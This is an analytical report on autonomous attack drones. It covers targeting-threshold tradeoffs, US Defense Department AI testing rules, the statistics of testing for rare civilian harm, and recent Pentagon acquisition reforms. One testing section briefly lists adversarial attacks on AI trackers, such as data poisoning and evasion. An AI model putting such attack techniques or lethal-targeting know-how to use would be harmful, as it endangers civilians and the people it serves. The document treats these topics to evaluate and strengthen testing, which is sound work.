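When Kish and colleagues let the threshold vary during the flight, the uncapped munition became steadily less selective. An unused munition has no value in this mission, so the best policy near the end of the search was to attack anything the munition encountered, a tactic they call "go for broke". As they tightened the cap, the best threshold became closer to constant. Varying the threshold improved the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4 percent, so a designer could forbid the tactic without reducing that chance much.

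The designer or mission planner sets the cap, and the model provides no basis for choosing it. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, developed a curve that does show the tradeoff, giving the best achievable chance of attacking the real target for each permitted chance of attacking a false one.

A cap on the error rate is also harder to guarantee than to set. Feng and colleagues warn that if engineers adjust a threshold until the error rate in their data equals the cap, the true rate may well exceed it. Engineers need a stricter threshold to leave a margin, but the system then misses more targets.

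### When communications fail

If drones always abort when jamming cuts the control link, the enemy could stop a whole attack with one jammer. But if they always continue, they rely on an identification made before the link was lost, and a bus may have pulled up beside the target truck since then.

The drone could instead continue only while *p* stays above the threshold. Suppose the operator is 99 percent sure when marking the truck, the threshold is 95 percent, and *p* falls by one percentage point for every ten seconds without the link. The drone should then break off after 40 seconds. In practice, nobody may know how fast *p* falls, and if the software overestimates it, the drone will continue for too long.

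The best case for continuing is that a commander can exercise control in advance. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2025) argues that people can establish meaningful human control without live oversight by setting parameters of use and limiting where they deploy a system. For example, a commander might limit a drone to ten minutes of operation on a stretch of road that civilians have left.

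How well this works depends on what the operator chose before the link failed. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) says that an operator who picks a specific target must verify it before launch. But if the operator picks only a category, such as enemy trucks, and leaves the weapon to find an individual truck, Sari argues that the operator cannot complete the legal duty of verification when switching the weapon on, because the duty applies to the actual object of attack, which nobody has identified yet. Sari contrasts this with the Red Cross's suggestion that the operator must complete verification before launch. On either view, losing the link is a more serious problem for a drone that searches for any enemy truck than for one that follows a truck the operator has already picked.

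### Speed and verification

A drone can often take another look before attacking, an option the simple threshold leaves out. Assume that a wrong engagement is ten times as bad as a miss and that the truck is 95 percent likely to be a valid target. The threshold is about 91 percent, so the drone should attack if it has to decide now, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 10, or half a miss. Now assume that a second look would settle whether the target is valid, but that the truck has a 20 percent chance of escaping in the meantime. The expected loss from waiting is 0.95 × 0.2, or about a fifth of a miss, so the drone should wait. Attacking at once becomes better only when the chance of escape exceeds about 53 percent.

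Looking longer also slows the search. Kish and colleagues note that the sensor's accuracy depends partly on the munition's speed, which determines how long it can examine each object. At a lower speed, the sensor is more accurate, but the munition covers less ground in the same time.

The case for speed is strongest in missile defense. Sari describes the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980, which finds, evaluates and engages incoming threats without operator input during the engagement. The crew could die if the gun fired too late, and militaries have mostly used such systems where few civilians could be hit by mistake. The same speed is harder to justify when there is time to wait, as with a truck that will stay parked for the next five minutes.

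If AI finds a target in one minute rather than ten, commanders could spend the other nine verifying it, but critics fear that they will attack sooner instead. Witnesses told Congress in September that AI leaves people less time to intervene, so human approval may not be enough to secure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern extended beyond weapons that choose their own targets.

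In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was writing about how fast the military should develop and field AI, and did not address how long an operator should study a target. But both decisions weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of error, and the memo gives no figure for either risk.

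### Restraints an enemy can exploit

An enemy who knows that a drone never fires within 100 meters of a school has a reason to park trucks beside schools. The rule then protects the trucks and brings the fighting closer to the children it was supposed to protect. Disguise has a similar effect. If soldiers start using delivery vans, any given van is more likely to be hostile, but the hostile vans are harder to tell from civilian ones, so the drone must either miss more soldiers or attack more deliverymen.

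The law of war answers part of this objection. It forbids using civilians as shields, but if the enemy breaks that rule, the attacker still has a duty to protect those civilians. A commander can also wait for the truck to leave or use a smaller weapon, and can keep the exact limits secret so that the enemy finds it harder to plan around them. But secrecy also makes the limits harder for outsiders to check.

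Removing a weapon's restraints can also endanger the mission, because an enemy may be able to exploit their absence. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) released a letter to Hegseth about the coming revision of Directive 3000.09, whose safeguards include geographic limits and a means of terminating an engagement. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into attacking friendly forces or civilians, and he asked whether the department had assessed this risk. Such an attack could also lead a host country to withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. The letter offers no evidence that an adversary has tried this, but the mechanism is plausible.

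### Harm from not acting

Holding fire can also get people killed. If the truck carries a rocket launcher, letting it go may lead to the deaths of soldiers or of civilians in the next town. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, observes that people assessing new weapons have always seen reducing the risk to friendly forces as a key benefit. Harm-avoidance assurance does not count these deaths because the drone did not cause them.

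The threshold formula can include them as part of C_miss. Suppose a wrong engagement kills two civilians on average, and a truck the drone fails to attack is certain to kill three soldiers. If every life counts equally and nothing else matters, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 3), or 40 percent. If only one missed truck in ten kills anyone, the expected loss from a miss falls to 0.3 lives and the threshold rises to 87 percent.

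The strongest reply to "people will die if we don't fire" is to ask how likely that is. A wrong engagement causes deaths directly, while deaths from holding fire depend on what the enemy does next and whether anyone else can stop it. Troops under threat might be able to move, or another weapon might intercept incoming rockets. When they have no such alternative and the enemy attack is imminent, the case for firing is much stronger. Even then, the legal duties toward civilians still apply, and a calculation that counts lives equally doesn't replace them.

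### When there is no conflict

A badly designed or badly tuned drone may make more of both errors than it needs to. In the invented example, a third setting with 75 hits and 30 wrong engagements would be worse than B in both respects, so one could reject it without discussing the value of a truck.

Better equipment can also reduce both errors. Engineers describe a sensor by a *receiver operating characteristic*, a curve that shows the detection rate at each false-alarm rate. Changing the threshold moves the drone along the curve, and improving the sensor or the model can lift the whole curve. In Kish and colleagues' formula, the number *c* represents the sensor's quality. At a detection rate of 80 percent, a sensor with a *c* of 10 mistakes about 29 percent of false targets for real ones, while a sensor with a *c* of 100 mistakes fewer than 4 percent.

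The Air Force thesis *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* found that munitions attacked false targets at a significantly lower rate when they shared observations and classified objects cooperatively. The benefit shrinks if the munitions misclassify the same objects, as drones with identical software may.

Even with a fixed sensor, avoiding harm helps the mission up to a point. A munition that can attack only once loses its chance at the real target if it strikes a false one. The uncapped munition of Kish and colleagues was therefore still selective for most of its flight, even though its only objective was to attack the target.

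Suppose engineers improve the drones in the invented example until they detect 95 percent of hostile vehicles, with false alarms on only 0.5 percent of the others. They now hit 95 hostile vehicles and 5 others. That is at least as good as A and B on both counts, so it is no worse overall, however the commander weighs hits against wrong engagements. But loosening the new sensor's threshold can still add both hits and wrong engagements. If it would raise the totals to 99 hits and 50 wrong engagements, the commander must again decide whether to take the extra hits. Each extra hit would come with about 11 more wrong engagements, compared with three in the original choice between A and B.

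## What do American defense tests of AI measure, and what do they leave out?

American defense tests of AI mostly measure whether a system does its job, including when an enemy interferes. They also cover some dangers to the people who use the system. The Defense Department's main manual for testing AI does not mention civilians. Measuring harm to them would take far more trials than measuring mission success.

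### Who tests what

*Test and evaluation* is a defense department's formal process for measuring a system before and after fielding it. It starts with developmental testing, in which the contractor and the program office buying the system look for faults and check whether it meets its technical requirements. In operational testing, a separate test organization within the Army, Navy or Air Force has trained operators use the system on realistic missions.

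The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the operational stage of testing. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The military services do most of the testing. Under *DOD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), DOT&E chooses which programs to oversee, reviews their testing and reports on it independently.

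The instruction requires operational testers to test a system like the one troops will receive, in all relevant natural and man-made environments and against the threats it is likely to face. For the self-steering attack drone, that would mean testing with smoke, jamming and decoys as well as against fixed targets in the open. Testers then judge up to four qualities.

| Quality | What it covers, in substance | A question about the attack drone |
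|---|---|---|
| Operational effectiveness | How well typical users accomplish the mission with the system in realistic conditions | Do soldiers hit the trucks they are aiming for? |
| Operational suitability | Whether troops can use and maintain the system in the field, including its reliability, safety and training | How many drones fail before launch, and can a new operator handle one safely? |
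| Survivability | Whether the system can avoid or withstand enemy action and still do its job | Does the drone get through when the enemy jams it? |
| Lethality | Whether the weapon does the intended damage to its target | Does the explosion disable the truck? |

A drone could do well on all four and still kill the family in the house next to the truck.

The tests are demanding by their own standards. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers many kinds of military systems, including weapons. Of the 11 systems that the office could judge for effectiveness that year, it found four effective, four partially effective and three ineffective. It found three of 13 suitable and six of 12 survivable. It considered only 16 of 26 test efforts fully adequate. The limitations it found included safety restrictions, and gaps in test ranges and instruments that made conditions unrealistic.

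### Testing a system that learns

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, sets specific rules for AI. Much of it deals with the basic problem that a machine learning model can do well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones.

The manual therefore divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set and tune it with another. They share a third with the testers so that both sides evaluate the model consistently. Only the testers have the fourth, the *independent test dataset*. It must contain no examples from the other three sets, represent real operations, and include unfamiliar cases. For the drone's tracker, the testers might hold back footage of trucks in a region or a kind of weather that isn't in the training pictures. If the developers had this footage, they could tune the tracker to it, even unintentionally, and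 a good score would then be weak evidence of how the drone handles unfamiliar trucks.

Testers also have to attack the AI. Live fire testing, which traditionally includes shooting at vehicles and ships to see what they can withstand, must for these systems cover several techniques an enemy could use:

- *Data poisoning* is tampering with the data that developers use to train or check the model.
- *Evasion* is deceiving the model, for example by painting a truck so that the tracker takes it for something else.
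- *Interrogation* is questioning the system to obtain information.
- *Extraction* is retrieving specific information or features from data.

Evasion tests are meant to protect the mission, but they may also protect civilians. If testers learn that a strip of paint can make a truck look like a bus, they have reason to check whether an ordinary marking can make a bus look like a truck.

Programs need a plan for monitoring the system after it is fielded and for identifying changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. Testers provide ways to detect a shift in the incoming data and to return to an earlier version of the model if the current one malfunctions.

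Officials carry out a *mission-based risk assessment* to decide how much testing a system needs. Under the manual, they should describe and, where possible, quantify risks to the user, the test objectives, the acquisition program, the outcome of the mission and the department's operations. The list does not include risks to civilians, whose deaths would count only indirectly, if they damaged operations. A team that followed the list literally would spend its test budget where the mission was most at risk.

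### What the scores count

A test strategy must include measures of the model such as accuracy, precision and recall. *Accuracy* is the share of all classifications that are correct. *Precision* is the share of vehicles the model classifies as hostile that are hostile. *Recall* is the share of hostile vehicles that the model identifies. In the previous section's hypothetical search area, with 100 hostile vehicles and 1,000 others, the same drones score very differently on these measures.

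| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 95 | 80 |
| Wrong engagements | 50 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 97.7% |
| Precision | 65.5% | 94.1% |
| Recall | 95.0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy is the least informative of the three measures here. A drone that never attacked anything would be right about all 1,000 harmless vehicles and have an accuracy of 91 percent. Recall is the detection rate, so it measures mission success. Precision comes closest to measuring harm, because every wrong engagement lowers it. A program that reports precision therefore collects some evidence about harm to bystanders, even if its only purpose is to estimate how many drones would be wasted.

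But precision depends on the mix of vehicles in the test. In the desert battle from the previous section, where hostile vehicles outnumber the others ten to one, setting A's precision would rise from 65.5 to 99.5 percent with no change to the software. Testers who fill a range with enemy vehicles will measure higher precision than the drone will have when soldiers use it near a town. Precision also gives an empty parked car the same weight as a full school bus. The manual sets no minimum for any of these measures and leaves each program to set its own required performance.

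### Where harm comes in

Testers must also evaluate system safety. The Department of Defense gives the example of AI accidents, mistakes or misuse that could cause "unnecessary harm to users, equipment, or other systems". This mentions equipment but not bystanders, though it is only an example, so testers may consider other harms.

Programs must also demonstrate that they follow the five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. In the manual's glossary, these have the following meanings:

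- *Responsible*: people exercise appropriate judgment and care.
- *Equitable*: the system is fair and unbiased.
- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods.
- *Reliable*: the system has well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within them.
- *Governable*: the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can shut it off if it misbehaves.

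The last of these could easily cover an attack on a bus, since that is an unintended consequence. But the manual gives no measure for it and refers testers to a separate toolkit for details.

Under other provisions, testers should measure how often the system performs unintended tasks and must evaluate the consequences of possible errors. Where Directive 3000.09 applies, they must also satisfy that policy, which aims to reduce unintended engagements by autonomous weapons. A careful team could use any of these provisions to justify counting wrong engagements and estimating who would have died in them, but a team short of time could probably comply with the manual without doing either.

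DOT&E explicitly addresses civilian casualties in another part of its work, through a joint group it manages that develops software for choosing weapons and predicting their effects. It reports that the group gave 14 partner countries tools and data, including tables of "collateral effects radii" and other aids meant to limit collateral damage and civilian casualties. A planner could use such a table to see whether the blast would reach the house next to the truck. The table would not show how often the drone's tracker picks the wrong vehicle, so the AI would still need its own test.

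The manual also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions achieve a goal, and generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as a truck detector usually does. The department planned to add the two omitted types once it had mature ways to test them. In March 2026, DOT&E announced a general overhaul of testing policy and manuals to support Hegseth's plan for buying weapons faster.

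The office has done some work on generative AI outside the manual. Headquarters staff in the commands that defend North America wanted to use language models to summarize documents, so the office's joint test program developed procedures meant to save them time without losing accuracy or adding risk to their work.

### Advice for developmental testers

In 2025 the department published two guidebooks for the earlier, developmental stage. They give advice, not orders.

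The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) considers traditional comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many AI components. It cites the opacity of neural networks, outputs that are hard to predict, and results that a small change in the input can alter. Testers therefore can't safely generalize from the cases they tried to other cases. The guidebook recommends that testers join the project early and supplement physical tests with *formal methods*, which are mathematically rigorous ways of checking a system. It leaves a fuller treatment of safety engineering, generative AI and reinforcement learning to later editions.

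The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers machines that act physically on their own. It notes that when no human is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. A soldier with a rifle can see a bus and hold fire. If a drone has to make that choice after losing contact with its operator, developers must already have built in the ability to hold fire, and testers must have checked that it works. This is a good reason to test for harm to bystanders during development.

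The guidebook also warns that requirements for autonomous behavior are often incomplete, subjective or impossible to test. One of the methods it recommends is Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which starts by identifying the losses to prevent. The method leads testers to look for harm to civilians only if the program lists civilian deaths among those losses.

### Why rare harm takes so many trials

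The 3/*n* rule used earlier is an approximation for 95 percent confidence. For the exact formula, suppose a drone makes a wrong engagement with probability *p* on each flight, and testers fly it *n* times. If the flights are independent, the chance of seeing no wrong engagement at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 90 percent confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean flights to bring this chance down to 10 percent or less. For any confidence level *C*, the number is

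*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

The same formula applies to mission success. To show with 90 percent confidence that a drone completes at least 90 percent of its missions, testers set *p* at 0.1 and need 22 successes in a row, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. The number of missions required grows quickly as the failure becomes rarer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures (90% confidence) | Failures to expect in 30,000 flights at that rate |
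|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 3 |

The acceptable rate of harm is usually much lower than the acceptable rate of failure, so harm takes more testing. A commander may accept a drone that fails one time in ten, since a second drone can finish the job, but few people would accept a drone that attacked the wrong vehicle that often.

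A test of 22 flights gives very little evidence about harm. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle once in 100 flights still has an 80 percent chance of completing all 22 without a wrong attack. Testers could then report a perfect record for a design that would attack the wrong vehicle about 300 times across the department's first order of 30,000 drones.

Live flights are hardly a practical way to test this kind of weapon down to a rate of one in 10,000. The drones are single-use, so 23,025 flights would consume more than three-quarters of that order and, at 20 flights a day, take over three years. One wrong engagement would raise the requirement to about 38,900 flights. If the developers retrained the tracker in the second year, the testers might have to start again. They could save drones by carrying the tracker past targets on a reusable aircraft, but they would still need just as many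 encounters.

### Trials that count

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions in which soldiers will use the drone, but both assumptions are easy to violate.

Flying past the same bus 23,025 times in the same light is closer to one trial than to 23,025. Less extreme repetition also reduces the effective number of trials. If testers fly in batches of 100 at one site, and the results within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of flights by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 23,025 flights are then equivalent to about 2,100 independent flights, which would support a claim that the harm rate is below roughly one in 900.

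A flight over an empty range does not test whether a drone would cause harm, because the range contains nothing it could wrongly attack. DOT&E's latest annual report has a long chapter on what testers lack, including stand-ins for enemy fighters, submarines, missiles and radars. It calls for neutral traffic on cyber ranges, but not for civilian vehicles or buildings on physical ones.

Testers can reduce the number of trials by staging the dangerous situation. Suppose a bus comes near the target on one flight in 100. To keep attacks on buses below one in 10,000 flights, the drone must attack fewer than one in 100 of the buses it encounters. Testers could show this at 90 percent confidence with 230 encounters, each with a different bus, in which the drone never attacks. That is a manageable number of trials, but the result also depends on the estimate of traffic. On a road where a bus comes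 near on every tenth flight, the same drone could make ten times as many attacks on buses. The method also covers only the hazards that testers think of, so tests with buses would not reveal that a drone attacks ambulances.

### What simulation can and cannot add

Simulation can cheaply test the tracker on a million virtual buses in fog, at dusk or half-hidden behind a wall, without endangering anyone or using up a drone. The manual requires test strategies to include simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions, among other purposes.

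Simulation is most useful for finding failures. If the tracker attacks a virtual bus that has a ladder on its roof, testers can put a ladder on a real bus and repeat the test. The discovery is useful even if the simulation is crude, because the real test will confirm or refute it.

Showing that failures are rare is harder, because a clean record in simulation is only as reliable as the simulation. If the virtual buses are all cleaner than real ones, every run will share that error, no matter how many there are. If testers compare the simulation with 230 varied real encounters and the two agree every time, they can be 90 percent confident that the simulation is wrong about fewer than one encounter in 100. That is not nearly precise enough to support a claim about a failure rate of one in 10,000, since the disagreements could include all the dangerous cases.

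DOT&E calls for rigorous and continuous comparison of simulations with physical tests. In fiscal 2025, it rejected one test plan and one master plan because they lacked the resources for this. It also wants the department to invest in a credible "synthetic range" for autonomous systems, where developers could run the real software or hardware in realistic simulations.

### Who is left to do the testing

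On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the office that oversees this work, to cut its staff and end its contractor support. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The positions in GAO's table add up to 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The land warfare branch went from 19 posts to five. The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025.

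Hegseth's order described some of the office's functions as "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory" and an obstacle to getting the best systems to troops quickly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he put the savings at $300 million a year. DOT&E's leadership says the list is shorter partly because the office merged some entries and dropped programs that no longer met its criteria. It also wants to combine contractor, developmental and operational tests so that the department does not pay three times for the same information.

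This is partly right, and GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. But AI tests can only be combined to a limited extent, because results from the developers' own data can't replace results from data they have never seen. Somebody independent has to collect and guard the unseen data.

GAO's main finding was that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff members told the auditors that they now covered more programs, or programs in fields they did not know, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. These warnings come from people with a stake in the office, and GAO's summary names no faulty weapon that reached troops. But there was at least one gap in oversight in August 2025, when DOT&E lacked the staff to observe a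 cybersecurity assessment of the department's office software.

The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that the money wasted on faulty weapons will far exceed the savings from the cuts, and that troops will go into combat with badly tested gear. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released a letter in which members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth what analysis had supported the cuts. They give a higher starting figure for the civilian staff, 126, and point out that only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons were on the oversight list in February. DOT&E staff told GAO they feared that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

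The letter's argument is about the safety of American troops, readiness and public money, and doesn't mention harm to foreign civilians. Even if Congress restored every post, the testers would still use a manual that doesn't mention those civilians.

Operational testing may face a further cut. Its budget was $348.7 million in fiscal 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $112.4 million, about two-thirds less, according to the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the appropriations act when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the 2027 defense budget, so the figure was still only a request. The defense authorization law for fiscal 2026 requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties, so the department would have to argue that a third of the 2026 budget is enough.

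The shortage of AI expertise predates the cuts. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported DOT&E's view that testers lacked the facilities, tools and skills to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI. DOT&E's March 2026 report has no chapter on AI. In the workforce section, the office asks for people with skills in software integration and data analysis to help quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, and plans to study what expertise was lost in the recent reductions. The office also lists a completed report to the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

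Outsiders now have less information about these tests. According to Warren's letter, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31, 2026. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded an explanation. The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an annual report in a form that doesn't need protection from disclosure. POGO has posted copies of the removed documents.

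## How do requirements documents and fielding rules set the balance?

Aims stated as numbers in a requirements document take priority over aims stated only in words. The government pays a contractor to meet the number and testers check it, while an aim without a number is easy to drop when a program runs short of time or money. The American process has long required programs to address the protection of American troops, but it had no equivalent rule for harm to civilians. Since August 2025, the Department of Defense has also loosened the process to get weapons to troops sooner.

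### From a need to a pass mark

Suppose infantry units can't destroy enemy trucks because the enemy jams their drones. Officials record this as a mission need. They then choose performance attributes (the measurable qualities a solution should have) and give each one a minimum value, called the *threshold*, and a desired value, called the *objective*. They call the most important attributes *key performance parameters*. The program office writes the values into a contract specification, and testers turn it into a pass mark.

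In this hypothetical program, one aim becomes a number and the other does not.

| Stage | Hitting enemy trucks | Sparing other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Mission need | Destroy enemy trucks despite jamming | Avoid needless harm to civilians |
| Performance attribute | Detect at least 70 percent of enemy trucks, ideally 95 percent | Keep mistakes to a minimum |
| Contract specification | Detect 70 percent at one kilometer, by day and at dusk | Follow applicable law and policy |
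| Test criterion | Detect at least 77 of 100 trucks | None |

The pass mark is 77 trucks out of 100 because a drone slightly below the minimum would find at least 70 by luck nearly half the time.

Suppose the program is over budget, and the engineers could save money by removing a second camera that helps the drone tell trucks from buses. If detection stays above 70 percent, the cheaper drone still meets the contract. Lowering the 70 percent threshold would be harder, because under a 2023 U.S. Air Force guidebook, officials who want to change a key performance parameter after its approval must update the requirements document and seek approval again. The requirement to keep mistakes to "a minimum" gives no number, so mistakes can increase slightly without anyone having to seek approval.

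The guidebook also requires the lead test organization to confirm that the attributes are testable and measurable. "Keep mistakes to a minimum" would probably fail that check. Officials could then delete the requirement or replace it with a number, which would make it much stronger. When they approve the document, they assess the risk to the program of missing the performance values, in terms of cost, schedule and technical maturity. The guidebook's list of things to check at that point doesn't include risks to people outside the program.

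### One requirement written twice

Recall the two drone settings in the area with 100 hostile vehicles and 1,000 others: A finds more of the hostile vehicles, and B attacks fewer of the others. An official could write the requirement in either of these ways:

- *Detection only*: the system shall detect at least 70 percent of hostile vehicles at one kilometer.
- *Detection with a cap*: the system shall detect at least 70 percent of hostile vehicles at one kilometer and shall mistake no more than 1 percent of other vehicles for hostile.

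| What the contractor delivers | Hits | Wrong engagements | Detection only | Detection with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that attacks every vehicle | 100 | 1,000 | Passes | Fails |
| Setting A | 95 | 50 | Passes | Fails |
| Setting B | 80 | 5 | Passes | Passes |
| A drone that never attacks | 0 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

Under the first wording, a drone that attacks everything gets a perfect score. No contractor would offer one, but the wording still favors drones that attack more. If the contract pays a bonus for reaching the desired 95 percent, the contractor can earn it by changing a setting to move from B to A, which adds 45 wrong engagements. With the cap, the contractor can earn the bonus only by improving the sensor or the software.

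The cap also exposes disagreements. If officials ask for 90 percent detection and keep the 1 percent cap, neither setting passes. They can pay for a better sensor, accept fewer detections or raise the cap, but someone has to make that decision in writing. Without a cap, the contractor makes the decision by choosing a setting, and the government may never learn that there was a choice.

A cap requires more testing. If testers demand 230 encounters with harmless vehicles and no mistakes, B will fail about two times out of three, even though it meets the cap. If they instead allow up to 10 mistakes in about 1,540 encounters, they get the same 90 percent confidence and B passes about five times out of six.

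The contract must also define "other vehicles". A drone could easily meet the cap in a test full of motorcycles, so the specification should name the vehicles that look most like the target, such as delivery vans and buses.

### What every program had to include

For 22 years, the Pentagon's main process for setting requirements was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, known as JCIDS. A council of the services' vice chiefs reviewed requirements that affected more than one service. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Manual for the Operation of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2018) made four key performance parameters mandatory:

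- *Energy*, which concerns the fuel and power a system needs.
- *System survivability*, which concerns whether it can avoid or withstand attack.
- *Force protection*, which concerns the safety of the people who use it.
- *Sustainment*, which concerns keeping it ready for use.

Earlier editions had also made training and network connections mandatory.

Force protection deals most directly with injury and death, but only on one side. AcqNotes' *Force Protection Key Performance Parameter*, an unofficial guide based on an older manual, describes its purpose as preventing or mitigating hostile actions against "friendly personnel, military and civilian". That would include an American contractor riding in a convoy but not a family living beside an enemy truck. According to the guide, the parameter was mandatory for crewed systems, so a program buying an uncrewed attack drone might not have needed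 it.

The Pentagon's testers did quantify this kind of harm. DOT&E's *Force Protection and Personnel Casualties* calls for them to evaluate how well a system protects its occupants in combat, with measures such as "expected casualties" and details of the type and severity of injuries. The Department of Defense's *Defense Acquisition System / AAF / JCIDS* (2023) quotes a passage of the 2021 manual under which requirements for personnel and system safety, including accident prevention, contributed to force protection.

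System survivability also helps protect any crew. None of the four parameters covered people the weapon might wrongly attack. A program could add its own attributes, including a cap on wrong engagements, but the mandatory list gave it no reason to.

### The replacement for JCIDS

On August 20, 2025, Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to dismantle JCIDS within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. Each service now sets its own requirements. Under a version of the order dated November 7, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the old council ranks the most important operational problems every year instead of approving individual services' documents. A new board recommends funding to solve the top problems,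 and a new engineering group runs experiments on them with industry.

The order also requires the services to review their own procedures. One goal is to give acquisition officials more flexibility to make "performance trades" that speed up delivery, reduce cost or take advantage of new technology. Another is to remove reviews and certifications that add little value. Officials will find it easiest to trade away an unquantified quality, because nobody can show how much of it the program has lost.

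The change has a reasonable purpose, and it removed no limit on civilian harm, because JCIDS never required one. The four mandatory parameters may outlive JCIDS, since the 2018 manual describes them as statutory. A service that wants a cap on wrong engagements can now usually adopt one without waiting for joint approval. A service official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) welcomed the faster pace but asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?", apparently concerned about whether each service's weapons would suit the rest of the joint force.

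### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth's AI strategy, a Department of War memo dated January 9, 2026, launches seven lead projects. Each must hold a first demonstration with users within six months and report monthly on how quickly it deploys and updates its systems. The projects range from giving AI models to three million military and civilian staff to developing AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

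Under Hegseth's memo, officials must rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact, and base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Hegseth did not ask for a count of wrong engagements or injuries. Officials could include civilian harm when they define mission impact, but the memo does not require it.

Hegseth also wants the latest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A month may be plenty of time to test a model that summarizes documents, but a model that helps choose targets needs much more evidence. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 takes 23,025 error-free cases, or about 768 a day over 30 days. A computer can easily run that many, but experts would have to write the cases and judge the answers. They could reuse the cases for the next model,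 as long as no developer had trained on them.

The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles in hiring, contracting, data sharing and approval to run software on military networks. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The department's AI testing manual, its system safety standard and Directive 3000.09 are all department policy, so the board seems able to waive at least parts of them. It cannot waive an act of Congress or the law of war. Some waivers would do no harm, such as when two offices demand the same paperwork. But the memo doesn't require the board to estimate how much risk a waiver adds, whereas the safety standard requires a named official to accept any risk that remains.

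The memo's best-known sentence ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", but does not define alignment. AI researchers usually call a system aligned if it pursues the goals people intend. A badly aligned drone might attack a bus, but it might also ignore an enemy truck. Hegseth therefore ranked speed above assurance that a system will complete its mission, as well as assurance that it will avoid harm.

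### What delay can cost

People can also die because a system is fielded late. If an enemy fields effective AI drones first, soldiers who lack them may die, and so may civilians in the towns those soldiers fail to defend. An army that looks weak may also fail to deter a war that kills far more people than faulty software would. If the new system is more accurate than the old one, delay leaves civilians exposed to the less accurate weapon for longer.

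Senior Pentagon officials think the department has waited too long to adopt AI. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department has historically used too little AI. According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, the Pentagon now treats delay as a strategic risk to readiness and deterrence.

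The system and the circumstances determine whether delay or error is the greater risk. Suppose an army at war loses 20 soldiers a month for lack of a new drone, so three more months of testing would mean 60 more deaths. The drone may have a hidden fault that raises its rate of wrong engagements from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Over 30,000 flights, the fault would cause 270 extra wrong engagements and, at two deaths each, 540 deaths. If every life counts equally, waiting is worthwhile only if there is more than an 11 percent chance (60 ÷ 540) that testing will find such a fault and let engineers fix it.

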